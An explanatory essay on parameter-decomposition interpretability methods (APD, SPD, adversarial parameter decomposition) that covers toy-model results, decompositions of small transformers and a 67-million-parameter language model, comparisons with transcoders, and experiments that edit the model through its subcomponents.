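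A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons that had learned to compute x + ReLU(x) for every input. Because there are twice as many functions as neurons, most neurons have to take part in several. The researchers trained 130 components, since some always ended up unused, and obtained one for each of the 100 functions. When they removed half the components at random, the output barely changed as long as the components for the active inputs remained, but otherwise the error grew sharply. Some components also computed part of a second function, which happened more often when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

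APD was impractical for anything larger. Each component has as many parameters as the network, so 1,000 components for GPT-2 small would have 85 billion parameters. The results also depended heavily on k, which a researcher would have to guess in advance for a real model.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), which they published in June 2025 after moving to Goodfire. SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a full component takes a million numbers and a rank-one piece takes 2,000. A mechanism that needs a higher rank or several layers appears as a group of subcomponents that are active together.

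SPD also replaces attributions and k with a learned score. Each subcomponent c has a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each input, which states how far one can ablate it without changing the output. A small auxiliary network predicts g_c from the subcomponent's own response to the input. During training, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random factor

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g_c = 1 always stays whole. One with g_c = 0.95 can lose up to 5%, and one with g_c = 0 can lose any amount. Training pushes the output of this partly ablated network towards the original output, and a penalty pushes every g_c towards zero. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high score only if the network needs it.

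The ablations are partial and random because complete removal can miss a dependence. Suppose two subcomponents contribute +5 and −5 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would look unnecessary. If they are instead multiplied by random factors of 0.7 and 0.2, they contribute 3.5 and −1, and the output shifts by 2.5. Training then has to raise their scores or find a different way to split the weights.

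The table compares the two methods on toy models of superposition. Each number is the average length of the recovered columns relative to the true columns of W, so 1 is a perfect result.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, extra identity matrix | not recovered | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, extra identity matrix | not recovered | 1.031 |

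The last two networks have an additional identity matrix in the middle, which passes the activations on unchanged. In the smaller network, SPD split W into five subcomponents and the identity matrix into two that were active together. The researchers did not have to guess the right number, because they supplied 20 subcomponents for each matrix and the surplus shrank to almost nothing.

The results on the network with 100 functions are harder to judge. Like APD, SPD split the matrix that leads into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. APD had also split the matrix that leads out of the neurons into about 100 parts, but SPD returned it as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had not been sure beforehand which answer was right. They concluded that APD had been wrong because of a badly chosen k, and pointed out that SPD matched the original computation more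 closely. They may well be right, but a toy model is a weak test of a new method if researchers use that method's output to decide the right answer.

SPD also worked on a version with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers, where APD had been too sensitive to its settings. Results on the multi-layer networks still varied with the random seed. The researchers grouped subcomponents into components by inspection, which would not be possible in a network whose mechanisms nobody knows.

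### Transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to networks that process sequences. They added a small attention layer to the part of SPD that predicts causal importance, because whether a piece of a weight matrix matters for one token can depend on the tokens around it.

Their first target was a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. It had learned to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat the token after it, which requires an induction circuit. Five of the six matrices they examined needed one subcomponent each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied, needed eleven, plausibly because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The subcomponents were active at the positions where the known two-step circuit needs them. The decomposed network closely matched the original's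 outputs, but its attention pattern in the first layer was noticeably different.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The two sentences activated 96 subcomponents. In the first feedforward layer, two responded only to parts of Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict his sport and had little effect on the other sentence. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

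This was the first use of SPD on a language model not built as a test case, but two sentences cover very little of what GPT-2 does. With so few examples, the unused subcomponents can learn a new computation instead of describing the existing one. Christensen and Smith changed the training loss to discourage this. They inferred where the model stores these facts by suppressing weights, but they note earlier findings that one can edit a fact at a place where the network does not store it.

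### Decomposing gradients instead

A related method, *Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, drops the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) describe it in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They compare the network's output on one input with its output on another, randomly chosen input, and compute the gradient of the difference with respect to the parameters. They then look for a set of low-rank directions such that a few of them can reconstruct each gradient. On the toy model with five features, the five directions matched the columns of W almost perfectly, although the reconstruction error was 19%, which they attribute to interference between features. Moving the weights along one direction mainly affected the output for the matching feature. Their results on a transformer and an image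 network are preliminary.

### Does the summing requirement hide the parts?

A commenter on the online announcement of SPD argued that faithfulness makes the method uninformative. The commenter expected SPD to return a whole matrix as one piece if the layer holds more features than it has dimensions and the matrix transforms them all. The matrix leading out of the 50 neurons seemed to be an example. The commenter also expected the true parts to add up to more than the weights, because in superposition the same weights serve several computations.

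For example, a faithful method has to return the toy model's extra identity matrix whole, rather than split it into one rank-one piece per feature. The matrix receives five features in two dimensions. A rank-one piece that passes on one feature at full strength has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1, so five of them would sum to a matrix with trace 5. The two-dimensional identity matrix has trace 2, so no five such pieces can add up to it.

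One of the authors replied that this is the right answer when a network applies one linear map to everything, because the network does nothing separate with each feature at that point and splitting the map into five would invent structure. SPD judges a subcomponent by its effect on the network's output, so it can still split a matrix that feeds into ReLUs if different inputs need different pieces of the matrix. The author also rejected the claim about sums. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, but in the group's theory of superposition, a network cannot contain more circuits than weights, and the circuits' weights do add up to the network's.

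The reply answers the objection for the identity matrix, but the disagreement about real networks depends on how they use the matrices leading out of their neurons. The author expects these matrices to act mostly as single linear maps, because reading out each circuit separately would add too much noise, while the commenter expected separate parts for separate computations. The author conceded that none of the toy models directly showed SPD splitting a matrix into more subcomponents than its larger dimension. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the group's next method, adversarial parameter decomposition, explicitly allows this. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), the method also doesn't require the subcomponents to sum exactly to the original matrix. It keeps the difference as a residual, which it ablates at random during training.

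## Whether weights reveal a network's parts better than activations do

The Apollo group turned to weights partly because it doubted how much activations can show about a network. In January 2025, shortly before the group announced its first decomposition method, Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai argued that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations describe the recorded activations compactly, but the network may not use them in its computation.

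Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder needs only one active dictionary entry at a time if it has an entry for each kind of object, but two if it has separate entries for colours and shapes. Because it is trained to keep few entries active, it will learn "red square" as a single feature, although no later layer uses that combination. Changing the sparsity penalty probably won't help, because the activations are the same however later layers use them.

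Activations can also contain patterns that the network does not use. If a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve but the network processes them separately, the curve still appears in its activations. A researcher could easily mistake it for something the network had learned.

In a third example, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². Their activations vary in several directions, but the next layer uses only the one weighted sum that approximates x². The outgoing weights specify that direction, while the activations don't distinguish it from the others.

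### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

In another of Bushnaq's examples, a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. The 50 dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a combination of them. Some circuits use the animal's identity, for example to recall a fact about elephants, while others use the attributes, such as to work out that a furry animal could be a problem for someone with an allergy. The model therefore uses 1,050 features, but no single dictionary can have all 1,050 values as its coefficients, even if a researcher already knows every feature.

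A version with one animal and two attributes shows why. Let size and furriness be perpendicular directions of length one, and let the bear direction be 0.8 of size plus 0.6 of furriness. When the text mentions a bear, a circuit that reads the bear direction gets 1, one that reads size gets 0.8 and one that reads furriness gets 0.6. A dictionary with all three directions and these coefficients adds up to

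1·bear + 0.8·size + 0.6·furriness = 1.6·size + 1.2·furriness,

which is twice the real activation. Halving the coefficients corrects the total, but the dictionary then has 0.5 for the bear where the circuit reads 1. The bear circuit also appears to get half its input from the bear entry and the other half from size and furriness.

In the full example, a circuit that reads only "elephant" would appear to depend on fifty attributes as well. A dictionary of animals alone makes the animal circuits look simple, but a circuit that reads size has small links to all 1,000 animals. A dictionary of attributes alone has the opposite problem. Bushnaq proposes finding the circuits in the weights first and then seeing which directions each one reads, so that different circuits can have different descriptions.

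### The defence of activations

Critics of the example replied that the attributes are the true units. If an elephant is only a sum of attributes, the network cannot distinguish it from a rabbit with the same attributes, and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination. Bushnaq answered that the circuit for elephant facts still reads that one combination, which a diagram based on attributes would show as fifty separate links. By the critics' reasoning, individual neurons would also count as true units, since every feature is a combination of neurons, but descriptions in terms of neurons are hard to understand. Bushnaq expected the problem to remain even if each animal also had a random part of its own, but had not checked this carefully.

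A stronger defence is that researchers can look beyond one layer. They can change a feature and see whether the output changes, which would expose the curve that the network doesn't use. They can also combine the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to find the effect of red. One critic thought knowing which human-readable concepts a network represents would already be a great success, even if the network divides them up differently.

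Chughtai and Bushnaq's side replied that the whole job of a decomposition is to work out the features from later computation, so anyone who needs that step has conceded the point. This argument counts against methods that look at only one layer, but it doesn't show that researchers have to decompose weights, because transcoders and similar tools also use information from more than one layer. Chughtai and Bushnaq thought such tools were a step in the right direction but doubted that the standard versions solved all the problems. They also acknowledged that their argument was not conclusive.

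Activations may also be necessary for judging safety. A classifier with the same weights could be harmless when it separates one pair of categories and dangerous when it separates another, and we can't tell what the categories are without knowing the inputs. Parameter decomposition also uses activations to predict which subcomponents matter, and researchers label a subcomponent by looking at the text on which it is active. The practical question is therefore whether using the weights as well as activations leads to better parts.

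### Ablations chosen to cause damage

Goodfire's latest method, adversarial parameter decomposition, allows a direct comparison on a small language model. The group presents it as a way to study a network's computations as well as the activations they produce. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, announced in May 2026, keeps the previous method's rank-one subcomponents and causal importance scores, and mainly adds a stricter ablation test and a penalty on how often a subcomponent is used.

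The previous method ablated subcomponents by random amounts to detect when two of them cancelled, but random amounts can still hide a large dependence on the ablated subcomponents. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, one adds 0.1 to an output and the other subtracts 0.1. Multiplying each contribution by its own random factor between 0 and 1 typically shifts the output by about 0.4, because the errors from different pairs mostly cancel. Keeping all the positive contributions and removing all the negative ones shifts it by 10.

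The new method searches for such damaging combinations while the decomposition trains. A second optimiser adjusts the ablations, within the limits set by the importance scores, to make the output as wrong as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues left this step out, they could find ablations that made the model perform worse than random guessing.

This robustness is meant to let explanations of single inputs add up to an explanation of the whole network. A decomposition could have one invented component for every training input, each producing the right output for that input only. For any training input, removing all the other components would leave the output intact, so the decomposition would look perfect even though it is only a lookup table. Leaving some of the other components in place would change the output and expose the problem.

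The test can also be too strict. In superposition, circuits that an input doesn't need still add a little noise, which normally averages out. The 100 pairs above could be noise of this kind, and an optimiser that can tailor its ablations to each input could always make the noise add up. The researchers therefore require the same ablations for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition.

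The other addition deals with subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. A rank-one piece might serve one computation when the activations point along its input direction and another when they point the opposite way. The older penalty on causal importance gives no reason to split it, because the network needs one half or the other whenever it needed the whole. The new penalty grows slightly faster than the number of uses. A subcomponent that is fully important at n positions in a batch costs

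n·log₂(1 + n).

The penalty for one subcomponent needed at 1,000 positions is about 9,970. For two subcomponents each needed at 500 positions, the total is about 8,970, so training favours splitting the one into two.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, then decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 remained alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, the model used about 2% of these live subcomponents (205) at each position in a text.

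A separate transformer predicts the importance scores. The dimensions given in the paper imply that it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. In the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the group described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. That seems optimistic given this overhead, although the ratio need not be the same for larger models.

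The researchers used a metric called pretraining compute recovered to measure how much of the model the decomposition captures. It is the share of the original model's training compute needed to reach the decomposed model's loss. A score of 10% means the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
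|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the residual | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random ablations | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small differences between these losses matter because even a small improvement late in training takes a lot of compute. Measured in compute, the model loses about nine tenths of its training when it runs with only the important subcomponents. The group notes that it could easily have trained the decomposition to score better, but that a decomposition can do so without capturing the original computation. It also compares its figures with those for a sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The two models differ so much in size that this comparison isn't very informative.

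The results are worse when an attack searches for the most damaging ablations. The researchers measured the divergence between the outputs of the original and ablated models, which is zero when the two agree. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160-step attack makes the model confidently wrong. Some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can make the decomposition considerably more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

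The stricter test still changed what the researchers found on individual prompts. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction. When they simply removed all the others, six were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. Four of the six carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

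The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they leave out much of the computation, including whatever suppresses other predictions. Under adversarial ablation, they gave "her" a probability below 0.0005. When the researchers included such ablations in their search, they needed 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under adversarial ablation. They suspect that many published circuits also leave out much of the computation, because most methods for finding circuits don't test them adversarially. Even the researchers' larger diagram records only how strongly subcomponents influence each other, not the functions that connect them.

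### Comparison with transcoders

The group trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four feedforward layers with them at once. For a given number of active parts, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting parts. The comparison favoured parameter decomposition because the group had trained it to reproduce the model's final output, but had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations.

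The advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the final output too. They tested two arrangements, one in which each replacement layer received the original model's activations and one in which it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. The table gives the increase in loss, with the best result for transcoders tested in the arrangement they had trained on.

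| Method | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that had learned what its layer does should work both on its own and with all four transcoders in place. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had instead learned to compensate for particular errors. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less brittle. They raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on their own and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place. The results support the claim that parameter decomposition is more stable, but not that it is more accurate in every setting.

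Parameter decomposition also showed less feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to divide features more finely. When the number of available subcomponents ranged from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). The number of active transcoder features, however, grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. Of the features in a small transcoder dictionary, 57% had more than one close match in a dictionary eight times as large. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest parameter decomposition had more than one close match in the largest.

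The researchers tested how coherent the parts were by having a language model try to pick out an unrelated text from among texts that activated the same part. When they ignored importance scores below 0.1, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output.

Parameter decomposition was less consistent than ordinary single-layer transcoders when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. They matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical directions. The single-layer transcoders scored 0.81, while the input and output directions of the subcomponents scored 0.52 and 0.48. Transcoders trained on the final output did no better than the subcomponents. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally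 faithful decompositions because it is so degenerate, which would be a problem for a programme that aims to find a description free of arbitrary choices.

### Attention

Parameter decomposition has its clearest advantage in attention layers, because transcoders and sparse autoencoders have not worked well there. Researchers usually study one attention head at a time, but a computation can be spread over several heads, and a single subcomponent of an attention matrix can span all of them.

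One head in the model's second layer mostly attends to the previous token, and several others do so to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix, which determines what a position attends to, and one in the key matrix, which determines which queries the position matches. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks.

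A commenter suggested that the method depends on each component mattering for only a few tokens. One of the researchers gave the previous-token pair as a counterexample, because both subcomponents are important at more than 96% of positions. But the researcher accepted that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

### Editing the model through its subcomponents

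If subcomponents are real parts of the network, changing one should have a predictable effect. One subcomponent was active on the first characters of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. The researchers replaced its output direction with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, but LoRA, an ordinary fine-tuning method that trains small low-rank additions to a model's weights, could do better. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers called their example "cherry picked" because they had chosen a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents.

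In *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition* (June 2026), Bushnaq tried a different kind of edit, changing only the strengths of existing subcomponents to destroy the same model's ability to predict German without harming its English. The first attempt rescaled 16 subcomponents and often damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian too. Bushnaq had accidentally told the AI agent running the experiment to protect only English. According to their labels, most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general, and only one responded to German alone.

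Training just that one number worked better. It reduced performance on German to chance level with as few as four German tokens of training data, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens for the same result. The best solution reversed the sign of the subcomponent and left French and Spanish almost untouched. LoRA damaged both languages even when Bushnaq restricted it to the matrix that contained the subcomponent.

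Performance on Italian still got worse, apparently because the subcomponent also responds to Italian and its label was wrong. The comparison of training data is also less impressive than it looks, because the decomposition and labels had already used a lot of German text. Bushnaq acknowledged that this was, in a sense, cheating.

A commenter asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done as well, since it would have had the same head start. Bushnaq replied that the comparison was hard to set up because an autoencoder's features are directions in activation space, so there is no corresponding number in the weights to adjust. One could instead subtract a "German" direction from the activations, but Bushnaq had not tried this, and subtracting a constant might also disturb text in other languages.
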